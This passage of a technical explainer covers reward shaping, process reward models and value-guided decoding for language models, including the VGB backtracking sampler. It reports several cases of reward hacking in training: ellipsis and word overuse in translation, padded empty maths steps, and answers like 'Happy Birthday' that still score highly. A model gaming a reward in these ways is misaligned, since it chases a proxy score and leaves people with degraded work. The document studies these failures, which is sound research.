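| Summary | Utility | Reward for choosing the continuation | Reward for finishing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −1.5 | +1.6 | 0.1 |
| B, explained well | 0.9 | +1.5 | −1.1 | 0.4 |
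| B, garbled | 0.3 | +1.5 | −1.7 | −0.2 |

Every total is 0.5 below the utility.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to all reward changes that preserve the optimal policies.

The condition is easier to check in text generation because there is only one way to reach a prefix, which is to write its tokens in order. Any rewards that depend only on the text so far are therefore changes in a potential, which is their own running total. If the partial rewards add up to the same number for every finished text, the best text stays the best. If they don't, the program can restore this guarantee by subtracting the running total at the last token.

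### Slow learning and wrong utilities

The theorem describes the best policy, but training stops long before it reaches one. A bad potential can waste much of the training.

In a plain policy gradient, the program credits each token with the rewards from that point on. With potential shaping, these add up to

$$\sum_{k=t}^{|y|} R'_k = u(y;x) - \Phi(x, y_{\le t-1}).$$

The potential before the token acts as a baseline, so it changes the noise in the update but not its average. Suppose the policy picks A and B equally often, there is no other baseline, and the potential of the opening sentence is 1.54 instead of the correct 0.54. Estimating the update for this choice to the same precision then takes about 27 times as many samples.

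The potential can also push the policy in the wrong direction if training does not add up the rewards to the end of the sequence. With $\lambda = 0$ in PPO's formula, a token's credit is only its own change in value. If the potential in the table above served as the value network, choosing B would earn +1.5 and choosing A −1.5, although A is better on average. The correction comes at the last step, and with $\lambda = 0$ it does not change the credit for the earlier choice between A and B.

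A Q-value is an estimate of how much reward will follow a particular action. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding potential-based rewards leads to the same updates as adding the potential to the learner's initial Q-values. The learner therefore starts with better estimates if the potential is good, but has to correct wrong estimates from experience if it is bad. The proof covers methods that store Q-values, so it is only an analogy for a language model trained by policy gradients.

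Shaping also preserves errors in the utility. If the judge overrates garbled explanations, a more accurate prefix value makes the updates less noisy and can lead the policy to produce such explanations sooner.

The cancellation can work against the designer, because it prevents the potential from correcting a flawed final score. Suppose careful human readers supplied the potential and a flawed judge supplied the final score. The readers' opinions would guide the early updates but cancel from the total, so the best policy would still be the one the judge scores highest.

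### Paying for every sentence

The simplest way to lose the guarantee is to pay the value itself at each step. Suppose every sentence earns the current prefix value, which stays at 0.5, and the finished summary also earns its utility:

| Summary | Utility | Sum of the sentence rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sentences | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Six sentences | 0.6 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

The longer, worse summary gets more total reward. Adding a sentence raises the total whenever it lowers the final utility by less than 0.5. If the program rewarded only the change in value, with a potential of 0.5 for the prompt, the totals would be 0.3 for the shorter summary and 0.1 for the longer one.

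The problem comes from summing the values. Li, Jiang and colleagues also rewarded each word of a paraphrase with the prefix value rather than the change in that value, but they credited each word only with the value at its own position. Earlier words therefore did not get more credit when the paraphrase was longer.

Shifting the values does not solve the problem. If 0.6 is subtracted from each, every sentence earns −0.1 and the policy gains by stopping early. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the general point that repeated bonuses can favour longer attempts or delay the ending. A one-time bonus cannot accumulate, but it can still change which attempt earns the most. If naming the court adds 0.3, a summary with a utility of 0.6 that names it gets 0.9 and beats a summary with a utility of 0.8 that doesn't.

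### Other departures from the theorem

Some methods reward changes in a learned score but don't set the final score to zero. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) derives a bonus for good reasoning from such changes and presents it as preserving the best policy. The prompt's score is zero, so the changes add up to the score of the finished response. That score differs between responses, so the proof that the best policy is preserved when the final score is zero does not apply. If the bonus is always smaller than the gap between a right and a wrong answer, right answers still rank above wrong ones, but the bonus determines which right answer ranks highest.

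Potential shaping with a zero end value has no effect on GRPO when every token gets the credit of the whole text. The shaping shifts every text's total by the same constant, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's mean. Partial rewards can affect this kind of training only if their sum differs between texts, which the theorem rules out.

Normalising each step separately also breaks the cancellation. Suppose one sentence raises the value by 0.2 and the next lowers it by 0.2. If the program divides each change by its typical size at that position, say 0.1 for the first and 0.4 for the second, the rewards become +2 and −0.5. The summary then gets a net reward of 1.5 even though its value hasn't changed. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, rewards the change in an estimated outcome but applies this reward at group level with GRPO's normalisation. The paper therefore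 presents the theorem as an argument for the design and claims no guarantee for the full training procedure. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) makes a similarly limited claim, on the grounds that the true value is unknown. However, the theorem doesn't require the true value, since it holds for any fixed potential whose end value is zero.

A learned potential usually changes during training, and two recent papers seem to disagree about whether the guarantee still holds when it does. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a proof by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee holds. *Length Value Model* (2026) says it no longer applies directly if the potential and the policy are updated together, and recommends a fixed potential.

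If the program scores all the prefixes of a finished text with the same version of the network, the intermediate values cancel exactly, but they may not if the network changes partway through. Suppose the old version values the opening sentence at 0.54 and the new version at 0.70. A program that adds the old value and later subtracts the new one leaves an error of −0.16 in the total. Even when the values cancel exactly, a value network trained on the old shaped rewards has to keep adjusting to the new ones.

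The theorem doesn't cover ranking losses because they never add up rewards. Pairwise Partial Rewards compares two tokens at a branch and raises the probability of the one with the higher value. If that value is wrong, no later reward corrects the resulting preference.

### A translation model that learned to write ellipses

Pang and colleagues trained a Chinese-to-English translation model with a reward for every word. To get these rewards, they trained a classifier on translations in which professional annotators had marked up to five of the most serious errors. The classifier predicted whether each word was free of errors, and its score for a word became that word's reward.

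Annotators had marked 98.3% of the ellipses in the data as free of errors. During reinforcement learning, the classifier's score for an ellipsis stayed close to 1, and the share of sampled translations containing one rose above three quarters. The total reward also rose, but BLEU did not exceed 21.0 in any run, compared with 23.1 before reinforcement learning.

In other runs, the policy overused different words. One was "conduct", which made up only 0.01% of the tokens in the annotated data, with about 95% of its uses marked as correct. In one translation, 66 countries had been able to "conduct the evidence" of a virus, whereas in the reference they had reported it. Another run produced "in accordance with" unusually often. Pang and colleagues suspect that suppressing these words would only make the policy overuse others, perhaps less obvious ones.

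Pang and colleagues attribute the failure to the accidental link between certain words and good marks. Adding up word scores between 0 and 1 probably made it worse, because any harmless extra word adds almost a full point, just as each extra sentence added 0.5 to the score of the summary above. The penalty for moving away from the starting model was too weak to prevent this. At their weight of 0.1, making an ellipsis a thousand times as likely at some point in a sentence adds a penalty of $0.1 \times \ln 1000 = 0.69$, which is less than the reward the ellipsis adds.

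### Step rewards in mathematics

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. These models work well for choosing among finished solutions. However, in their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) find that the advantage of process reward models is less clear in reinforcement learning, where rewards for whole solutions can work better.

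Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, show how the training can fail. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO on mathematics problems. A correct final answer earned 5 points, and each step also earned a score of at most 1 from the process reward model. The policy soon wrote many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula" as separate steps, which scored 0.96 to 0.98. Later steps shrank to single words and an emoji, which scored only 0.12 to 0.20 but still added to the total, which reached 146.42.

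As with the six-sentence summary, six steps at 0.95 earn 5.7 points, more than a correct answer does. In the process reward model's training data, a step was labeled correct if at least one of eight completions from it reached the right answer. An empty step rarely ruins a solution, so this labeling rule rarely penalizes it. If the program rewarded changes in the score instead, an empty step that left the score unchanged would earn nothing.

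The usual corrections for length did not reliably help. Gao, Xu and colleagues padded correct solutions with nonsense steps, repeats of a middle step or repeats of the final sentence. With a penalty for each step, the padded solutions could still receive more reward than the originals. Dividing the rewards by the number of steps worked for the first two kinds of padding but failed when the final sentence was repeated often enough. Averaging removes the reward for length itself, but a policy can still raise the average by repeating a step that scores above it.

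They also tried standardising the step scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.2, a step that scores 0.9 gets a reward of +1, so three such steps total 3 and six total 6. Standardising penalises weak steps but still rewards adding strong ones.

### Clipping and differences

Gao, Xu and colleagues propose two changes that put a limit on the total. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and sets any positive result to zero:

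$$r_k = \min(s_k - \eta,\; 0),$$

where $s_k$ is the process reward model's score for step $k$. Good steps earn nothing and poor ones lose points, so padding can never raise the total. The policy can instead avoid losses by leaving steps out. With a correct answer worth 5 points, a few small penalties will rarely outweigh it, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

The second change, Delta, pays each step its own score minus the score of the next one:

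$$r_k = s_k - s_{k+1}.$$

The next-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets none. The rewards from step $k$ to the end then add up to $s_k$ plus the reward for a correct answer, however many steps follow.

Delta resembles potential shaping, but it subtracts the next step's score instead of the previous step's. Each step therefore keeps credit for its own score, which can change which step earns the most credit. Suppose a bland step scores 0.97 and leaves a 45% chance of a correct answer, while a more useful step scores 0.60 and leaves a 50% chance. With 5 points for a correct answer, their average credits are 3.22 and 3.10, so training favours the bland step. Delta prevents credit from accumulating across steps, but the process reward model's mistakes can still affect the policy.

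The table gives accuracy on the MATH test problems, both when the model always picks its most probable next token and when it samples:

| Reward | Most probable token (%) | Sampling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correct answer only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| With a learned score for the whole solution | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| With step scores, after one pass | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| With standardised step scores, after two passes | 29.66 | 27.14 |
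| With standardised step scores, after five passes | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| With Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| With Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Within one pass over the data, training on plain step scores cut accuracy to less than half of the starting model's when the model always chose the most probable token. With sampling, accuracy fell by about two points. Standardising the scores only delayed the collapse. Adding a learned score for the whole solution changed almost nothing, probably because the program already checked whether the answer was correct.

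Clip and Delta clearly prevent the damage, but they improve accuracy little over a reward for correct answers alone. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, adding both to that reward changed accuracy under greedy decoding by between −0.42 and +0.86 points. With sampling, the gains were more consistent, between 0.4 and 1.8 points. With 5,000 test problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score has a standard error of about 0.65 points.

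### Taking the lowest score

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replace the sum of the step rewards with the lowest one. They credit every step up to and including the worst with the lowest reward, and every later step with zero. In the summary example, three sentences at 0.5 each and six at 0.5 each both get 0.5, so a summary no longer scores higher just for being longer.

To avoid rewriting the training program, they multiply each reward $r_i$ by a weight that is largest for the lowest rewards:

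$$r_i^* = \frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(-r_j/T)}\; r_i.$$

As $T$ approaches zero, every reward except the lowest goes to zero, so the ordinary sum of the new rewards approaches the original minimum. The experiments used $T = 0.1$.

The sum goes wrong in one of their examples, where the policy had to rotate a complex number. It wrote three preparatory steps and six calculation steps, and its answer was wrong. When each step's credit was the sum of the rewards from that step to the end, before subtracting a baseline, the preparatory steps got 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and the calculation steps all got negative credits. Training on these credits teaches the policy to write preparatory steps without solving the problem. The weighted version, with $T = 1$, gave all nine steps negative credits, with the most negative at the first wrong step.

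Cheng and colleagues trained the process reward model on PRM800K, a set of human judgements of solution steps. According to Gupta and Joshi, wrong references affect about 20% of its labels. With summed rewards, the training of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average accuracy on five sets of problems was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

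With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. Average accuracy, in percent, was:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Verified answers only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Lowest step score | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Lowest step score, with 10% verified answers | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

The runs with step scores matched the accuracy of the run with verified answers alone in about 30% as many training steps. The score of 53.3 depends heavily on one small test, AMC23, a competition set on which scores move in steps of 2.5 points. The mixed reward reached 82.5% on AMC23, while both other rewards reached 60.0%. The three averages on the remaining four sets lie between 45.3 and 46.0.

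Taking the minimum delayed reward gaming but did not stop it. When the policy trained on step scores alone, the share of correct answers dropped sharply at training step 270 while the process reward kept rising. Cheng and colleagues saw this pattern in every such run. The accuracies in the table come from each run's best checkpoint, which would be hard to find without verified answers because the process reward keeps rising after it.

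By then the policy was answering problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model reads a solution from left to right, so its score for a step can't depend on whether more steps follow. A polite phrase contains no mathematical error and gets a high score. Taking the minimum of the step scores may add to the problem, because another step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Verified answers for 10% of the problems were enough to prevent this failure in the main experiments.

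The baseline can also favour solutions with fewer steps. In one version, the program subtracted the average step reward of the other solutions from every step. If that average is positive, say 0.1, and two solutions each have step rewards that sum to 0.6, the one with three steps keeps 0.3 and the one with six keeps 0. The policy learned to put its whole solution into one very long step, which made scoring by steps pointless. Cheng and colleagues therefore spread the baseline over tokens and divided by the maximum length instead of the actual length.

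In another run, they doubled the weight of the step rewards relative to verified answers. Training went well until step 361, when long, repetitive solutions began to pass the answer check. Accuracy collapsed within five updates. Giving repetitive solutions a reward of zero helped little, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways that the repetition detector missed.

Process reward models can fail as a training signal even when their step scores are not summed. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that used one to score whole solutions, and accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 71.11% to 31.16%. In another experiment they describe, rephrasing a policy's solutions removed 43% of the reward it had gained from a process reward model. Much of the gain had come from wording, and changing how step scores are combined cannot correct that.

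### Comparing training with and without partial rewards

These failures do not show whether shaping makes a flawed utility more dangerous, because in Gao, Xu and colleagues' experiments the final reward was true correctness and the flaws were in the added step scores. A direct test would train one policy on a flawed utility's final score alone and another with potential-based rewards from the same utility, and have people rate both throughout training.

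Two of the experiments described earlier come closer. Qiu and colleagues gave the same sentence rewards either during the text or as one sum at the end, and the SCAR experiments divided up a score that ordinary PPO assigns at the end. Both kept the reward model fixed, and in both a judge model preferred the policy with partial rewards. Partial rewards therefore need not lower quality when the utility is imperfect. But both results rely on other language models to compare the trained policies, and these may share the reward model's biases. The results also don't show whether the policy with partial rewards would begin to overoptimise sooner if training continued.

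## Prefix values as a guide during generation

Prefix values can also steer a language model without changing it. At each step, the program takes the base model's log-probability for a candidate token $a$ and adds the value of the resulting prefix, multiplied by a weight $w$:

$$\text{score}(a) = \ln \pi_0(a \mid x, y_{\le t}) + w\,V(x, y_{\le t}a).$$

It then converts the scores back into probabilities and samples a token. As in FaRMA, this multiplies each token's base probability by $e^{wV}$ before rescaling.

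Scoring every token in the vocabulary is usually too slow. In their 2024 experiments, Rashid and colleagues scored only the ten most probable tokens, each with a separate pass through the reward model. They estimate that this added 47% to the computation when the reward model was a twentieth the size of a seven-billion-parameter language model. When the base model was the much smaller GPT-2 Large, the extra computation was 4.3 times the base model's own. Their later method, FaRMA, avoids these separate passes.

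Guidance gives finished texts the same probabilities as the best policy under the penalised training objective when $w = 1/\beta$ and the prefix values are $V_\beta$, the values under that objective. In the court summary with $\beta = 0.1$, $V_\beta$ was 0.60 for continuation A and 0.78 for B. If the base model picks A and B equally often, guidance picks B 86% of the time and finishes those texts well 99% of the time.

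Only differences in value between candidates at the same position affect their relative probabilities. If a value model scores every unfinished text 0.3 too low, all tokens that continue the text lose the same amount, and their probabilities relative to each other don't change. The error doesn't affect a token that ends the text, because the resulting text is finished. At $w = 10$, that token's probability relative to the others rises by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20, so the summaries would tend to stop too early.

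The weight needs tuning. On the TL;DR summaries, Rashid and colleagues measured an average reward of −0.02 at a weight of 0.5, 3.88 at both 1.5 and 2.0, and 2.65 at 2.5. At the highest weight, errors in the values probably override the base model's token probabilities, which favor fluent text.

A program could instead keep only the highest-valued prefixes, as beam search does, but this can fail even when the values are exact averages. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, by Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, gives an example, shown here for texts of 20 random bits. A text that starts with 1 always gets a reward of 0.002. One that starts with 0 gets a reward of 1 if its last ten bits are all 0 and no reward otherwise, for an average of 0.001. Beam search with up to 512 prefixes drops every text that starts with 0, so it gets a reward of 0.002. Sampling in proportion to base probability times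 reward produces texts with a reward of 1 a third of the time.

### Reward models trained on finished texts

ARGS, one of the methods compared earlier, uses an ordinary reward model as $V$. Such a model learns from pairs of finished texts by minimising

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred text and $y_l$ the other. No unfinished text appears in this loss. In their proof that prefixes can therefore get any score, Rashid and colleagues write a text's score as a sum of token rewards. A 50-token text then gives one equation with 50 unknowns, and infinitely many solutions fit it. In one of them the last token carries the whole score and every prefix scores zero. Guidance with this model would leave the base model's choices unchanged until the last token, although the model's training loss could not be better.

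The proof covers only what training permits, so a real network may still score prefixes sensibly. To test this, Rashid and colleagues sampled 40 pairs of human-written TL;DR summaries, left a quarter of the pairs whole and cut the others to 25%, 50% or 75% of their length. Two people then picked the more promising summary in each pair. Excluding ties, the reward model agreed with them on 80% of the full-length pairs but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of the shortened ones, which is about chance. Each figure rests on at most 20 judgements. Some of the disagreement may also come from the people's own errors, since they had to guess how the shortened summaries would turn out.

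The scores were better than chance when Rashid and colleagues used them for guidance. With GPT-2 Large on TL;DR, average reward rose from −0.11 without guidance to 1.57 with ARGS, with standard errors of 0.2 to 0.3. PARGS, which also trains the reward model on prefixes, reached 2.36. In English-to-German translation, ARGS lowered BLEU from 31.7 to 29.4 and PARGS raised it to 33.2, but the reported uncertainties of about 3.5 are larger than these changes.

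Training on prefixes does not make guidance exact either. Rashid and colleagues prove that PARGS chooses each token by the ratio of two penalised policies, one for prefixes of the current length and the other for prefixes one token shorter. In general, no single policy for finished texts has the same token probabilities as this ratio.

### Small errors over a long text

Finished texts can have the wrong distribution even when every prefix value is nearly right. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with a base model that writes the letters a, b and c equally often. A text passes if it contains no c. For such pass-or-fail tasks, they multiply each token's probability by the estimated chance of passing. With exact values, the guided model picks a and b equally often and never writes c.

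Now let the estimate be too high by a factor of $1 + e$ whenever the latest letter is a. The guided model then picks a with probability $(1+e)/(2+e)$, which is 0.524 for $e = 0.1$. The total-variation distance measures the effect on whole texts. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and here it grows with $e$ times the square root of the length. A normal approximation gives these figures for $e = 0.1$:

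| Length | Average number of a's (intended: half) | Total-variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 52 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 524 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,238 | 0.98 |

All of these texts still pass, so the error does not reduce utility, but it changes which passing texts the model writes. In a summary, a similar error might favour one phrasing or one kind of detail throughout.

The error in this example is systematic because every "a" gets too high a value. Independent random errors in each prefix's value would also make the distance grow with length, but they would make some texts too likely and others too unlikely. The overall share of "a"s would hardly change, so a reader might never notice the errors.

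In Rohatgi and colleagues' second example, the base model writes 0 and 1 equally often, and the utility is the share of 1s. With the penalty they chose, the best policy writes 1s 73% of the time. The value model lags by one token, giving each prefix the value that the previous prefix should have had. Both candidates for the next token therefore get the same value, which cancels, so the guided model writes 1s only half the time, even though each multiplier $e^{wV}$ is within a factor of two of the correct one. A value network for summaries could lag in the same way if it detected a false claim only after the sentence was complete.

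### Values that are exact for another utility

Whether errors accumulate depends on how neighbouring values fit together. Write $W$ for the multiplier that guidance applies to a prefix, whether that is $e^{wV}$ or the chance of passing. The guided model writes a whole text with probability

$$\hat\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_0(y \mid x)\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\frac{W(x, y_{\le t})}{Z(x, y_{\le t-1})}, \qquad Z(x, y_{\le t}) = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x, y_{\le t})\,W(x, y_{\le t}a).$$

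$Z$ is the average multiplier of the prefixes one token longer. If every unfinished prefix's multiplier equals this average, each $W$ in the product cancels the $Z$ of the next step, much as intermediate potentials cancel in reward shaping. This leaves $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,W(x,y)/W(x)$, so only errors in the multipliers of finished texts affect the distribution. If those multipliers are all within 10% of the correct ones, the total-variation distance from the correct distribution is at most 0.05 at any length.

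Values that meet this condition are exact for the utility that the multipliers of the finished texts define. The letter example violates the condition because a prefix ending in "a" has a multiplier 4.8% above the average multiplier one token later, and a prefix ending in "b" has one 4.8% below. These mismatches multiply together along the text.

A value network trained by regression is not guaranteed to meet the condition, but a ratio of two language models always does. If $W$ is a fine-tuned model's probability for a prefix divided by the base model's, then the average of $W$ over next tokens drawn from the base model equals the prefix's own value. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains why other researchers got better guidance from such implicit values than from separate value networks, though implicit values may be harder to learn.

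### Deleting tokens as well as adding them

A late value is useless for choosing the next token, but it can still reveal that the previous one was a mistake. Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), uses this information by sometimes deleting the latest token:

1. Start from the empty text.
2. List the possible moves from the current prefix, which are to delete its last token or to add any one token.
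3. Give deletion a weight of $W(x, y_{\le t})$, the multiplier of the current prefix. Give each added token $a$ a weight of $\pi_0(a \mid x, y_{\le t})\,W(x, y_{\le t}a)$, as in ordinary guidance. An empty text allows no deletion, and a text of full length allows no addition.
4. Stay put with probability one half. Otherwise choose a move in proportion to the weights.
5. After a fixed number of steps, return the current text if it is finished, or start again if it isn't.

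The pauses in step 4 stop the walk from alternating forever between even and odd lengths.

In the court summary, suppose the designer wants each finished summary to appear in proportion to its base probability times its utility. The base model picks A and B equally often, so 56% of the summaries should use A. Now suppose the value network gives B 0.9 instead of 0.48. With ordinary guidance, only 40% of the summaries then use A.

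VGB is just as likely to enter B from the opening sentence. At B, deletion has a weight of 0.9, the good ending $0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.27$ and the garbled one $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. When the walk moves, it therefore goes back 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the value of B were correct. The inflated value makes the walk more likely both to enter B and to go back from it. In the long run these two effects cancel, and 56% of the finished summaries use A.

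This works for any positive prefix values. Over a long walk, the program adds a given token to a given prefix as often as it deletes it, at a rate proportional to the base probability of the longer prefix times its multiplier. The walk can reach or leave a finished text only by adding or deleting its last token, so the time it spends there depends on that text's own base probability and final score. The values of unfinished prefixes affect only how quickly the walk settles.

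### The guarantee and its price

Rohatgi and colleagues prove their main result assuming that the final score is exact and that every prefix's multiplier is within a factor of $1+e$ of the correct one. For texts of length $H$, a walk of about $H^2(1+e)^4$ steps, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, then produces finished texts whose distribution is arbitrarily close to the intended one. The error $e$ doesn't have to be small. If the multipliers are wrong by a factor of two, the walk needs about 16 times as many steps as it would with exact ones, but it can still get arbitrarily close to the intended distribution.

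A walk may end on a finished text only about once in $H$ attempts, which raises the total to about $H^3$ steps. Making the walk pause longer at finished texts brings the total back to about $H^2$. For a 500-token text, that is 250,000 steps before constant factors, compared with 500 for ordinary guidance. Sampling whole texts without values until one passes can take far more steps. In the letter example with 100 letters, the base model writes a passing text about once in $4 \times 10^{17}$ attempts.

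A second theorem needs neither an exact final score nor a limit on every single error. It assumes that the ratio of the estimated multiplier to the true one, and its inverse, average at most $1+e$ over the texts the designer wants. The walk now takes on the order of $H^5$ steps, and the guarantee is much weaker. Except for a share $\delta$ of the intended texts, each gets at least

$$\frac{\delta}{48\,H\,(1+e)^2}$$

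of its intended probability. With $H = 100$, $e = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this allows a good text to be 58,000 times rarer than it should be. Rohatgi and colleagues did not try to optimise the dependence on length.

Ordinary training does not ensure even the weaker assumption. Value networks usually learn from texts that the base model writes, while guidance leads to prefixes that the base model may rarely write. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a tiny average error on the base model's texts can leave the values useless on the texts that guidance is meant to produce. Squared error also measures relative error poorly. Predicting 0.01 when the true chance of success is 0.0001 adds only about 0.0001 to the squared error, but the prediction is a hundred times too high. Rohatgi and colleagues show that adding a small constant to every value can help, provided the errors are small compared with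 the value of the prompt.

### Brackets, Python tests and a missing letter

For their first language-model experiment, Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small Transformer on balanced sequences of 32 brackets, mostly square ones. They then gave it a random opening of 16 round brackets, which it could seldom complete correctly. The value networks learned from 10,000 of its attempts. No method could check the finished sequence during generation:

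| Method | Correct (%) | Different correct texts | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8 | 43 | 17 |
| Ordinary guidance | 58.0 | 132 | 17 |
| Highest-valued of 8 sampled tokens | 97.5 | 18 | 136 |
| Highest-valued of 32 sampled tokens | 92.6 | 1 | 544 |
| VGB | 93.2 | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4 | 120 | 78 |

(Momentum makes the walk less likely to reverse direction.)

Always taking the highest-valued token gave correct but repetitive texts. VGB was nearly as accurate and kept the variety of ordinary guidance, but took 23 times as many steps. VGB's advantage depends on having no way to check the result. With a reliable checker, a program could repeat ordinary guidance until a text passed, which would take about 29 steps on average.

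A second experiment supplied exact final scores and measured how much the placement of opening brackets differed from that in the base model's own correct completions. It used 12 prompts that the base model completed correctly 1% to 10% of the time. The error averaged 0.39 for ordinary guidance and 0.25 for VGB, which did better on every prompt. VGB took 416 steps on average, compared with 604 for sampling from the base model until a text passed. VGB therefore saved about a third of the steps but was less accurate, because repeated sampling has no such error apart from sampling noise. Adding momentum to VGB raised its error to about that of ordinary guidance.

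In all of these experiments, the walk stopped at the first finished text, although the theorems require it to continue. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that this can bias the output. It may also account for part of VGB's remaining error.

The Python experiment used the pretrained model Qwen2.5-0.5B to write a test for a function that appends an item to a list. VGB and ordinary guidance both had exact final scores. The error in the distribution of list lengths was 69.8 for VGB and 92.2 for ordinary guidance, a gap of about two standard errors. The methods matched the types of object in the lists about equally well, and 37% of the lists were distinct with either method. VGB was more accurate than ordinary guidance when the value network's input was an average of the base model's internal states over the text so far, but not when the input was only the latest state.

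In the experiment closest to open-ended writing, the same model had to write a 32-token sentence without the letter "e". The base model succeeded in 6 of 10,000 attempts. The usual method blocks any token that contains the letter, and in one output it produced "hamburgars", presumably because it had already started a word that needed an "e". VGB can delete the start of such a word. For this task it needed only a rule that lowered a prefix's value according to how many tokens remained, not a trained value network. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent across a broad range of settings for that rule.

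### Faster methods and imperfect final scores

VGB is slow partly because it makes one move at a time. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a parallel alternative, sequential Monte Carlo. This method keeps $N$ prefixes and extends each by one token. It then draws $N$ prefixes from the results, with replacement, in proportion to how much the latest token raised their values, so promising prefixes tend to be duplicated and poor ones dropped.

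With enough processors, this takes a number of rounds proportional to the length of the text, compared with at least its square for VGB. The total work can still be large. If the values are exact and the intended policy never makes a token more than twice as likely as the base model does, the bound requires two million prefixes to guarantee a total-variation distance of at most 0.1 at 100 tokens.

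Practical results were much better than this bound suggests. With 32 prefixes, the method beat choosing the best of 32 complete solutions on most problems in MATH-500. But runs whose values fitted the intended distribution better did not generally give more accurate answers, and often gave less accurate ones. Better values did reduce the sampling error in a controlled task, imitating the model's response to a different prompt. Golowich and colleagues conclude that theories of sampling may not be enough to explain success on mathematics.

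Two other papers extend the theory of backtracking. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) shows that VGB belongs to a wider family of random walks that can rewind. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) adapts VGB to image generation and finds that errors in the values can slow the walk, and that guarantees for sampling do not necessarily hold when searching for the best output. Experiments on images and mathematics do not show how well backtracking would work for summaries.

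Summarisation usually lacks the exact final score that VGB's main guarantee requires. ROUGE needs a reference summary, which a new article does not have. A reward model or a judge can score the finished text, but VGB then converges to the distribution defined by that score. In the court example, garbled explanations should make up 19% of the finished summaries. If the judge scores them at 0.6 instead of 0.3, their share approaches 33% as the walk gets longer.

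Guidance from a poor verifier can also be worse than no guidance. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a question about dictionary guide words, the words at the top of a page that mark its first and last entries. A majority vote over the base model's unguided answers gave the correct answer. The verifier gave higher scores to solutions that confused guide words with words of related meaning, and guided sampling returned the wrong answer.
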